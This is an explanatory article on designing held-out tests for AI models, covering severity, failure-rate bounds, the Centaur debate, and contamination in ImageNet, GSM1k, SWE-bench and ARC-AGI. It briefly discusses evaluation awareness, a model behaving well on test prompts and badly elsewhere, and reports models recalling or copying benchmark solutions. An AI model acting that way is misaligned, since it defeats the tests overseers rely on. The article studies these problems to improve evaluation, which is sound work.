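# Held-out tests of AI capability and safety: how to design tests that are hard to pass by accident

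## What makes a test hard to pass by accident

A held-out test checks a claim against data that was not used to produce the thing being tested, much as a school sets exam questions that its pupils have not seen. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) find many of the practice's principles in Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on reading handwritten characters. Highleyman also mailed his data to other researchers. Held-out testing became the norm in machine learning in the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had spent years funding AI research that came with grand promises, and it wanted to know whether anyone was making progress. It began to set concrete problems, publish data for building solutions, and score each solution on data that its builders had not seen.

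AI researchers use such tests on both AI models and predictive models. An AI model is a trained system, such as a language model or an agent built on one (a program in which the language model takes actions, for instance by running code). The claim being tested may concern capability, which is what the AI model can do when it tries (for example, "it can repair faults in real software"), or propensity, which is what it tends to do (for example, "it does not deceive its users"). A predictive model is a rule, statistical fit or simulation that forecasts what AI models will do, such as a straight line drawn through five years of test scores and extended to next year.

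An AI model can pass a test it should have failed because it guessed correctly or had seen the answers before. A forecaster can do the same by trying fifty curves and publishing the one that fit. So a pass means little until we know how likely the test was to fail a model that should fail.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually split their data three ways. They use training data to set the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. They use validation data to choose among versions of the model, which includes decisions such as how large to make it, when to stop training, and whether to fit a line or a curve. They keep test data out of both steps and use them to score the finished model. Validation data can't replace test data, even though the model never trained on them, because picking the version with the best validation score also favours versions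 that got lucky on those data. In the strict sense, held-out data are data that played no part in building, tuning or selecting the system being tested.

The score is an average. Take a model f, n test items with inputs x and correct answers y, and a penalty ℓ for each wrong answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the empirical error as

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

while the quantity of interest is the expected error, the same average over the whole population of cases from which the test items came. The one is a sound estimate of the other if the test data are independent of the model, if the items are independent draws from that single population, and if there are enough of them.

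These conditions can fail in several ways. Contamination, in which test questions or answers reach an AI model through its training data or during the test, removes the independence. A distribution shift is a difference in kind between the cases used to build a model and those it is later used on, and it makes the developer's score accurate for the wrong population. Recent AI models also raise the problem of evaluation awareness, which classical theory did not have to cover. This is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on this. A model that does act on it could behave well on every test prompt and badly elsewhere.

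### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if the claim would very probably have failed it were the claim false. Under her weak severity requirement, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws, even if they exist. Under her strong requirement, passing a test is good evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none.

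A test's severity depends on the claim and the result, so the same test can be severe for a modest claim and weak for a more ambitious one. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) gives an example in which 100 readings of water temperature average 152 degrees Fahrenheit. The readings have a known standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the standard error of their average is 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98, because if the true mean were only 150, about 98% of such samples would have averaged below 152. For the claim that it is above 151, the severity drops to 0.84. For "above 153" it is 0.16, because a true mean of 153 would usually have produced an average higher than 152.

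In *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, Cella and Martin (2023) like the principle and expect most readers to find both requirements uncontroversial, but they think Mayo's measure is an awkward way to describe the support in one dataset because it relies on long-run error rates. They argue that standard significance testing can show that data conflict with a hypothesis but not that data support it. They would report two numbers for each hypothesis, one for how compatible it is with the data and one for how far the data support it. The dispute matters little in most tests of AI, since nobody can compute an exact severity when the possible flaws include things like a leaked answer key, but the calculation is easy in two simple cases.

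### A score of 40 out of 100

Suppose an AI model answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 40 right. A guesser has a one-in-four chance on each question, and the chance of 40 or more correct guesses is

P(X ≥ 40) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100−k), for k from 40 to 100, ≈ 0.0007

where C(100, k) counts the ways of choosing which k questions come out right. The average guesser gets 25, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. Only about one guesser in 1,450 reaches 40 in a single attempt (among a thousand guessers, the best one gets there about half the time).

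The same 40% can be worthless in another format. On a test of ten four-option questions, a guesser gets four or more right 22% of the time. With 100 two-option questions, a guesser gets at least 40 right about 98% of the time, and a score of 40 is below the 50 expected from guessing. A score should therefore be reported with a baseline, the score of a deliberately simple competitor. For an AI model, the competitor might guess or do nothing, while for a predictive model it often forecasts no change. A trend line is then credited only for the accuracy it adds over the no-change forecast.

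The claim can also be false even if the model isn't guessing blindly. An AI model that knows nothing about the subject but can spot one silly option in every question would guess among the other three, and would score at least 40 about one time in ten. Mayo's calculation also applies to this test. A score of 40 supports "its true accuracy is above 25%" very severely, since a model at 25% would have scored lower 99.9% of the time. The corresponding figure is about 83% for "above 35%" and about 13% for "above 45%".

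### A safety test with no failures

Safety tests often look for rare misbehavior, so a clean result can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an AI model misbehaves at random on one prompt in 1,000. The probability that it gets through N independent prompts without misbehaving is 0.999^N. For 100 prompts that is 0.905, so the faulty model passes about 90% of the time, and under the weak severity requirement a pass is not good evidence that the fault is absent. With 3,000 prompts the probability falls to 0.05. In a service that handled ten million prompts a day, the model would misbehave about 10,000 times daily.

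A general rule follows from asking which failure rate p would slip through N prompts just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/N. Zero failures in N trials therefore puts an upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of catching a failure. A hundred prompts without a failure rule out rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million prompts. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N. The 95% bound does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/N. That claim would require a judgement about how likely different rates were before the test.

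The rule assumes that the test prompts resemble use. If an AI model misbehaves only in long conversations and every test prompt is short, even three million clean results put no limit on how often it misbehaves in long ones. The prompts must also be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 situations make 3,000 prompts, but if the model's behavior depends on the situation, they provide little more evidence than 100 prompts would. The grader must also catch the failures. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/N.

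### The objection that severity should not matter

Some statisticians think a test's chance of error has no bearing on the evidence once the results are in. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence lies in comparing the likelihoods of hypotheses. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true, so what the test could have shown but didn't is irrelevant. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whose 2023 article Mayo sets out to answer, use the Bayes factor, the ratio of the likelihoods of two hypotheses. As they acknowledge, this ratio is the same whether or not the test was severe.

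The disagreement is sharpest over whether it matters how a tester decides when to stop. Suppose a tester compares two equally good AI models, checks the difference after every batch of questions, and stops as soon as it looks statistically significant. If the tester keeps going long enough, this is certain to happen. According to the likelihood principle, the answers provide the same evidence as they would if the tester had fixed the number of questions in advance. Mayo replies that stopping this way greatly increases the probability of a false finding, and that a measure of evidence is incomplete if it doesn't reflect this.

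Mayo's other main example is a search through the data. A drug trial finds no overall benefit, so the researcher compares patients by age, sex and employment until some subgroup appears to have done better. The likelihood ratio for that subgroup can be high, but Mayo asks how probable it was that the search would find a subgroup like this if the drug did nothing. A Bayesian could reply that the subgroup hypothesis deserves a low prior probability, which would cancel the high ratio. Mayo objects that the hypothesis may be perfectly believable, and that the problem is the method, which was almost certain to find something. She adds that strict Bayesian coherence forbids changing a prior because of the experiment one plans to run.

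Comparing just two hypotheses also leaves out others that could explain the same result. One white swan makes "90% of swans are white" infinitely better supported than "all swans are black", but it barely helps rule out the possibility that 30% or 60% are white.

The two camps still disagree, but their dispute matters less to someone designing a test than to someone interpreting a finished one. Mayo quotes Richard Royall, a defender of the likelihood approach, as accepting that the probability of misleading evidence is relevant when planning a study. The likelihood principle also depends on having all the data. A reader who sees only the score that a company chose to publish doesn't have all the data, and needs to know how the company arrived at that score. Preregistration, the practice of recording predictions and scoring rules before anyone sees the outcomes, provides some of that information.

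### Centaur and four kinds of held-out test

The more held-out data differs from the training data, the fewer shortcuts still work. Researchers have tested Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments, on data that differs from its training data to varying degrees, and they disagree about the results. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They wrote out the records of 160 experiments as text, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and trained Llama further to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

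The easiest held-out test is a random split, which withholds cases from training by chance. Binz and colleagues withheld 10% of the participants. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, existing cognitive models 0.56, and the original Llama 0.58. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the cognitive models about 57%. Centaur did best in all but one experiment. Critics put this at 159 of 160, although the cognitive models covered only most of the experiments. A random split rules out memorising individual answers, but it cannot expose a model that relies on some quirk of the experiments, because the withheld participants took part in the same experiments.

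A harder test uses new kinds of task. Binz and colleagues took a well-known decision task about spaceships and treasure, and tested Centaur on a version about magic carpets. They also tested it on a game with three options, when its training had included games with two or more than three, and on logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. Centaur beat the original Llama each time, and it beat a cognitive model in both cases where there was one to compare. Its win over the cognitive model on the three-option game is weaker evidence, because that model scored 0.98 (lower is better), only slightly better than the 1.10 from spreading the probability evenly over three options. Centaur scored 0.42. In another new task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people must work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025),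 in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that a model made for that task predicted people better than Centaur did.

A test is even harder to pass by accident if every case dates from after the model was finished, because its builders could not have used the answers even by mistake. The magic-carpet, three-option and reasoning studies appeared in print between 2020 and 2022, before Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024. Binz and colleagues could keep these studies out of their own training data, but the dates don't rule out that Llama's training data included descriptions of them. For predictive models, later cases can also distinguish between rules that fit the earlier data equally well. Suppose one rule doubles each year and another adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Both give 1, 2 and 4 for the first three years, so hiding one of those years at random will never separate them, but by the eighth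 year the first gives 128 and the second gives 29.

The most demanding of the four is a deliberate change to the conditions. The tester alters or removes something that ought to matter and checks whether the model responds as it should if the claim is true. This is routine in other sciences. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how researchers studying the effect of a law look for the same effect before the law came into force. If they find it, something other than the law is producing it.

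Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made changes of this sort on the four tasks where Centaur does best. In one condition, they deleted the task instructions and kept only the record of the session. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always press J. In the harshest, they deleted everything except the participant's choices, leaving a string of letters. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices were left.

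The misleading instruction is the weakest part of this evidence. Centaur could see from the participant's past choices that they were not pressing J every time, and a sensible forecaster would trust those choices over the instruction. The result with the bare letters is stronger evidence, because a model that sees nothing of the task cannot be predicting how people respond to it. Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports a similar result and attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in past choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. But Centaur does make some use of the task text, since Liu and Ding found that it predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions.

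Habits of repetition explain how a poor model of a person can still predict that person well. Namazova and colleagues describe a game with two options, one of which pays off more often until, without warning, the odds swap. A rule that says "same choice as last time" predicts nearly every move of a player who adapts, and misses only the switch. Let the rule play by itself and it never adapts at all. When they let Centaur play by itself, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all, though it had out-predicted Llama on the same game. (The players it had to predict in that game were simulated. The data for their other two tasks came from people.)

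Binz and colleagues had also run tests of this kind, which they called a much stronger check than prediction. In one game, which measures how people balance exploring against exploiting what they already know, Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same game but tracked how choices changed over the course of a round, and on that measure Centaur did not behave like people. Both findings can be true because a model can match people's totals with a different pattern of choices, and the game was designed to measure that pattern.

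In the most quoted result, Centaur could often recall a list of 256 digits, while people can repeat back about seven. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist, reported this in a comment on Mayo's blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. Centaur would also produce a correct answer in a reaction-time task in one millisecond, or in whatever time the experimenters asked for. Records of human participants contain almost nothing that could reveal these behaviors, so holding out a tenth of the records for testing would not have revealed them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Centaur's makers for not testing it severely and argues that successful prediction is not explanation.

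Bowers and colleagues sent their criticism to *Nature*, which had published Centaur. By Bowers's account, the editor rejected it because Centaur's makers had acknowledged that the model is not a theory and should not be expected to hold in extreme situations. Bowers replied that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited short-term memory.

The defence works for some claims about Centaur but not others. Binz and colleagues leave a unified theory of cognition to future research, and a machine that merely predicts doesn't need to forget as people do. But they also say Centaur can predict and simulate people "in any experiment expressible in natural language". Repeating a list of digits is such an experiment, and the wider claim fails on it.

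*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to the hope that Centaur might grow into a theory, because the model could in principle fit any behavioural data, human or not. Serious theories of memory rule some things out, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes. Centaur as trained is somewhat less flexible than the objection suggests. When Binz and colleagues had it predict an artificial player instead of people, its accuracy fell from 64% to 35%. Even so, we may learn little about Centaur in particular from a good fit. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models, with no special training on the spaceship task, a description of the task's structure. Those models fit human choices about as well as Centaur did.

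Centaur may still be a useful stand-in for people when researchers are trying out ideas, and a held-out test can check this more modest claim too. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of human choice from experiments that each used 25 artificial participants simulated by Centaur. The theories then had to predict people's choices in ten experiments that the agents had not used to develop them.

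## Old tests rewritten from scratch: ImageNet, grade-school mathematics and SWE-bench

A test set that has been public for years may no longer be held out. Developers may have tuned their AI models to it, or the models may have trained on its answers. One way to check is to write a new test by the old recipe, run the same models on both, and look at the gap between the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a gap into three parts, which can be written as

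rise in error = (L_D − L_S) + (L_D′ − L_D) + (L_S′ − L_D′)

Here S is the old test and S′ the new one, D and D′ are the populations their items came from, and L is a model's error rate on each. The first bracket is the amount by which the old test understated the model's error rate because of tuning or memorised answers, and it is the only one of the three that gives a reason to distrust the old scores. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is luck in drawing the new items.

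When a model scores lower on a rewritten test than on the original, researchers can easily use the number of items to bound how much of the gap could be due to luck. To tell whether the old test inflated the score or the new test is harder, they need extra evidence, such as how people do on both tests, how the gap varies across many models, or whether a model can recite the old test.

### ImageNet

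ImageNet is a collection of photographs that a model must sort into 1,000 categories, such as "goldfish" or "throne". By 2019 researchers had competed on it for almost ten years, and most had tuned their models on the same images they used to report their scores. This made ImageNet a good place to check whether a test becomes less reliable with reuse.

Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, for pictures from about the same years. They paid online workers to look at grids of 48 pictures and select those that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Pictures with a low selection frequency tend to be confusing. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could choose ten new pictures for each category with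 about the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones.

Models did 11 to 14 percentage points worse on the 10,000 new pictures. The best one fell from 83% to 72%, while luck in the draw would account for about one point. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope of this line is why Recht and colleagues did not blame test reuse. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, the later models should have dropped the most. But AlexNet, an early model, lost 12.5 points, and the best model lost 10.7. They acknowledged that this doesn't rule out tuning that inflated every model's score equally. They also found that they could change the scores substantially by choosing different pictures from the same pool. When they took the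 pictures that workers selected most often, the models did 2 points better than on the original test. They concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the extra difficulty to chance in the votes used to select the new pictures. They compare the selection to matching coins. One pile holds trick coins that always land heads, and another holds fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time, about one in a thousand, those coins match the trick coins' record but will land heads only half the time on later flips. The Flickr pool likewise held a larger share of confusing pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already removed most of theirs. Many of the new pictures that matched ImageNet's on ten votes had therefore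 scored well by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. In the earlier measurement, the new pictures had scored slightly higher. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. The same bias will affect any copied test if the candidate items are harder on average than the originals and the measure of difficulty is noisy.

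Test reuse has caused surprisingly little overfitting elsewhere too. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review by Liao, Taori and colleagues, reported little or none on several popular benchmarks and in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, though most of the studies it reviewed covered only classification.

### GSM1k

With language models, contamination can inflate the scores on an old test even if nobody has tuned anything.

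Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for this in GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They had people write a new set, GSM1k, without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took that many steps. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for language models. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

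They checked in three ways that the new problems matched the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder for them. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, also scored about the same on both sets. This last check is the weakest, because both models are so poor at arithmetic that their scores could not have dropped much.

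Scores fell by as much as 8% on the new problems. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and Mistral's family did worse, whatever its size. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models that did worse could do a good deal of arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorization explained the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test questions. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the questions a higher probability did tend to have bigger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly). A version of Mistral with extra training in mathematics had one of the biggest drops, yet it assigned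 the questions a rather low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a very high probability and hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. Memorization is probably part of the explanation, but developers can also inflate a score by training on very similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model does best on the test.

A model may have seen the original questions even if its score doesn't drop on the new ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the problems anyway, so remembering them adds little to its score.

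Memorized answers can raise a model's score considerably when the problems are hard for it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a small open model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three full copies of each of six tests, most of them in mathematics. It averaged 53.3% on those tests, against 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Seeing the answers raised the average by about 11 points but left it far below a perfect score, and there was no gain on one of the six tests. A contaminated model can therefore have an unremarkable score.

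### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether an AI model can repair real software. It pairs bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects with the code changes that the projects' programmers made in response. The model gets a report or request and the code as it was before the change. It passes if its own change makes certain failing checks succeed without breaking anything that worked before. The projects' programmers wrote these checks, and the model doesn't see them. The first version, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and released 500 of them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

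SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the test's checks were faulty, and models recalled some of the answers.

To look for faulty checks, the company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the checks required details that a correct repair didn't need. To pass one task, for instance, a model had to create a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

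OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole test is probably lower than 59.4%. But 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, or 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models passed tasks of this kind, which is evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the task did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

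To look for recalled answers more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. A separate model graded how much came out, and in the worst cases another check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the task description. Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened, so the exercise proves that contamination exists but doesn't measure its effect on the scores. Recalled repairs raise a score, while the test's other fault, bad checks, lowers it.

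### Old repairs and new ones

A fresh set of tasks can help measure the effect. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) built one from 1,319 bug reports and requests in 93 Python projects, dating from January 2024 to April 2025. Their best combination, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the agent program OpenHands, solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new tasks with identical settings.

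The researchers suspected that models had overfitted to SWE-bench, and they split the new tasks by project. The agent solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that were also in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the other 1,103. That difference could easily be due to chance. Even on the familiar projects, the agent did only about half as well as on the old test, so unfamiliar projects can't explain most of the 24-point gap between the two tests. The new tasks may also be harder, because engineers removed unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified by hand, whereas an automatic process built the new set and checked mainly that the original repair passed. The gap therefore combines contamination, tuning and difficulty in unknown proportions.

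Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the old tasks. They reworded the description, renamed the project's files and functions (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), shuffled the order of the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. The bug and the checks stayed the same, so a model that can find and repair a fault in unfamiliar code should do about as well as before.

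| AI model | Old tasks, original | Old tasks, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini model was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop is not comparable with the others. For the three models tested on each change separately, renaming lowered scores the most, by 6 to 7 points. Rewording the description lowered one model's score by 2 points and did not lower the other two.

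The disguise might make any task harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that dated from after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. If the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on the old tasks, the model would have solved only four or five fewer, a difference small enough to be masked by chance. The number of actions the model took is better evidence. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on the old tasks, mostly to find its way around the code, but only 8% more on the new ones.

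So these models do rely on having seen the old projects before. They may remember the repair: in a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues found that every model they examined could recall parts of the repair or its checks for more than 18% of the tasks. They may also know the project well, as an experienced programmer would. In one case the disguise raised the number of actions from 37 to 217, but the agent still arrived at the same repair. Knowing the project is a fair advantage if the claim is that the agent can repair bugs in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, but not if the claim is about a company's private code.

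Mathematics competitions make it easier to control for difficulty, because students sit a new paper every year. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 papers of two American competitions, AIME and HMMT, using students' results to convert scores from one year to the other. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 paper than this conversion predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The difference was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

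Each exam has only 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems, and a few problems that happen to suit machines better than students could raise every model's score. That can't explain why QwQ-Preview-32B is so far above the rest. Without a control like this, the dates alone can mislead. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares scores on competition problems from before and after the end of each model's training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older problems, but in some competitions the difference was mixed or reversed, probably because difficulty varied too.

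### How long a fresh test lasts

Once a new test is public, it starts to lose its value as a held-out test, just as the old one did. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the olympiad problem set IMO-Bench, predicts that its own problems and solutions will end up in training data. GSM1k's problems were initially kept private, but they still had to be sent to AI companies to test the companies' models. A few were held back in case the rest leaked.

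The alternative is to keep replacing the questions. SWE-bench-Live describes a plan to add tasks every month, and MathArena runs models on each competition within hours or days of its end and marks any model released after the competition. This rules out memory of the exact questions, though not of similar ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found close matches for eight from AIME and one from HMMT. They say these were mostly easy and made little difference to the results. The supply of new problems is also limited, since only a few competitions each year are hard enough to challenge the best models.

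New questions don't help if the method of producing them is flawed. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose longer and more realistic tasks also came from the histories of software projects. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. A separate review by engineers put the number at 249, or 34% of the public tasks. The faults were familiar ones, such as checks that required details missing from the task description. Programmers had written those checks to confirm one particular change, and such checks rarely accept every correct solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular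 AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's history. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for tests that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that a leaderboard should publish its audit results, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Removing the tasks that *BenchChecker* (2026) identified as contaminated lowered the success rates of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8%. For all ten, the rates fell by more than 20% on repairs that would take a person one to four hours, and by less than 10% on those that would take less than an hour. This fits the pattern from GSM1k, where memorization seemed to make the least difference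 for models that could solve the problems anyway.

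## Tests whose questions the developer never sees

New questions stay useful for longer if AI developers never read them. The organizers of a discussion session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argue that fully private benchmarks make contamination "impossible by design". But most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so a tester has to send the questions there. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that this is riskier than giving an exam to people, because people forget most of the questions and a server can store them all.

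The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, and the research organization Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test FrontierMath, have handled this differently. So has a group that tested a Google model in August 2026 in what it called a double-blind evaluation.

| Test | Who writes the questions | Who else can read them | Where the AI model runs | What the developer gets back |
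|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, semi-private set | ARC Prize Foundation | Nobody by agreement, but they pass through the developer's servers | Developer's servers | Overall score |
| ARC-AGI, private set | ARC Prize Foundation | A few trusted parties | Offline contest machines | Overall score |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians working with Epoch AI | OpenAI, except for the solutions to a held-out part | Usually the developer's servers | Overall score |
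| Double-blind test | MLCommons and the Singapore AI Safety Institute | The evaluators | A sealed part of a Google Cloud computer | Results without the prompts or responses |

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI in 2019. In its first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer must be right, and a grid can have up to 900 cells, each in one of ten colors, so a random guess will almost never be right.

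The second version, from March 2025, has 1,000 training tasks and 120 evaluation tasks that anyone can download, plus 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which it sends to a developer's servers once the developer has agreed not to keep them. It acknowledges in its testing policy that a few tasks could still leak, so it calls the set semi-private.

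The private tasks are used in a contest where entrants submit a program. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that the program runs for at most 12 hours on four graphics processors, without internet access. *Continual-ARC* (2026) protects its own hidden tasks in the same way and describes the principle as "the code comes to the tasks". This protects the tasks well, but it excludes the leading commercial models because their developers won't hand them over.

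To look for tuning to the public tasks, ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores, and for outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2 it expects them to be within 3 percentage points of each other. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Land suggests that the program may have generalized slightly less well to the hidden tasks, and also mentions two technical problems with the official run. OpenAI's no-retention mode had switched off the model's tools, and OpenAI's servers were unreliable at the time. But luck in the choice of tasks could also explain the gap. If the tasks in each set are independent draws, the standard error of the difference is

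√(0.761 × 0.239 / 120 + 0.729 × 0.271 / 120) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 points. A gap of 3 points is therefore weak evidence of tuning, and its absence would be weak evidence against it.

Hidden tasks also give less protection if they closely resemble public ones. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions that a program confirms are correct. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes developers' training has covered the first two versions this thoroughly, by accident or on purpose. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are ARC's codes for the colors, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The model had evidently learned the format well, though this doesn't show that it had seen any hidden task.

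The foundation launched its third version in March 2026 and tried to make the hidden tasks less like the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists as 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. To make sure that nobody could win by luck, the foundation had a program play at random for a million steps and required every level after the introductory one to remain unbeaten. A level's score also depends on how many actions the player takes. At launch it was

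(human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

so a model that needed ten times as many actions as a person got 1% for the level.

An early experiment shows why hiding the games matters. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a control program made by hand for a game they knew. It scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that later agents came close to full marks on all 25 public games, but warns that this is not a held-out result because the newest models may have trained on material about those games.

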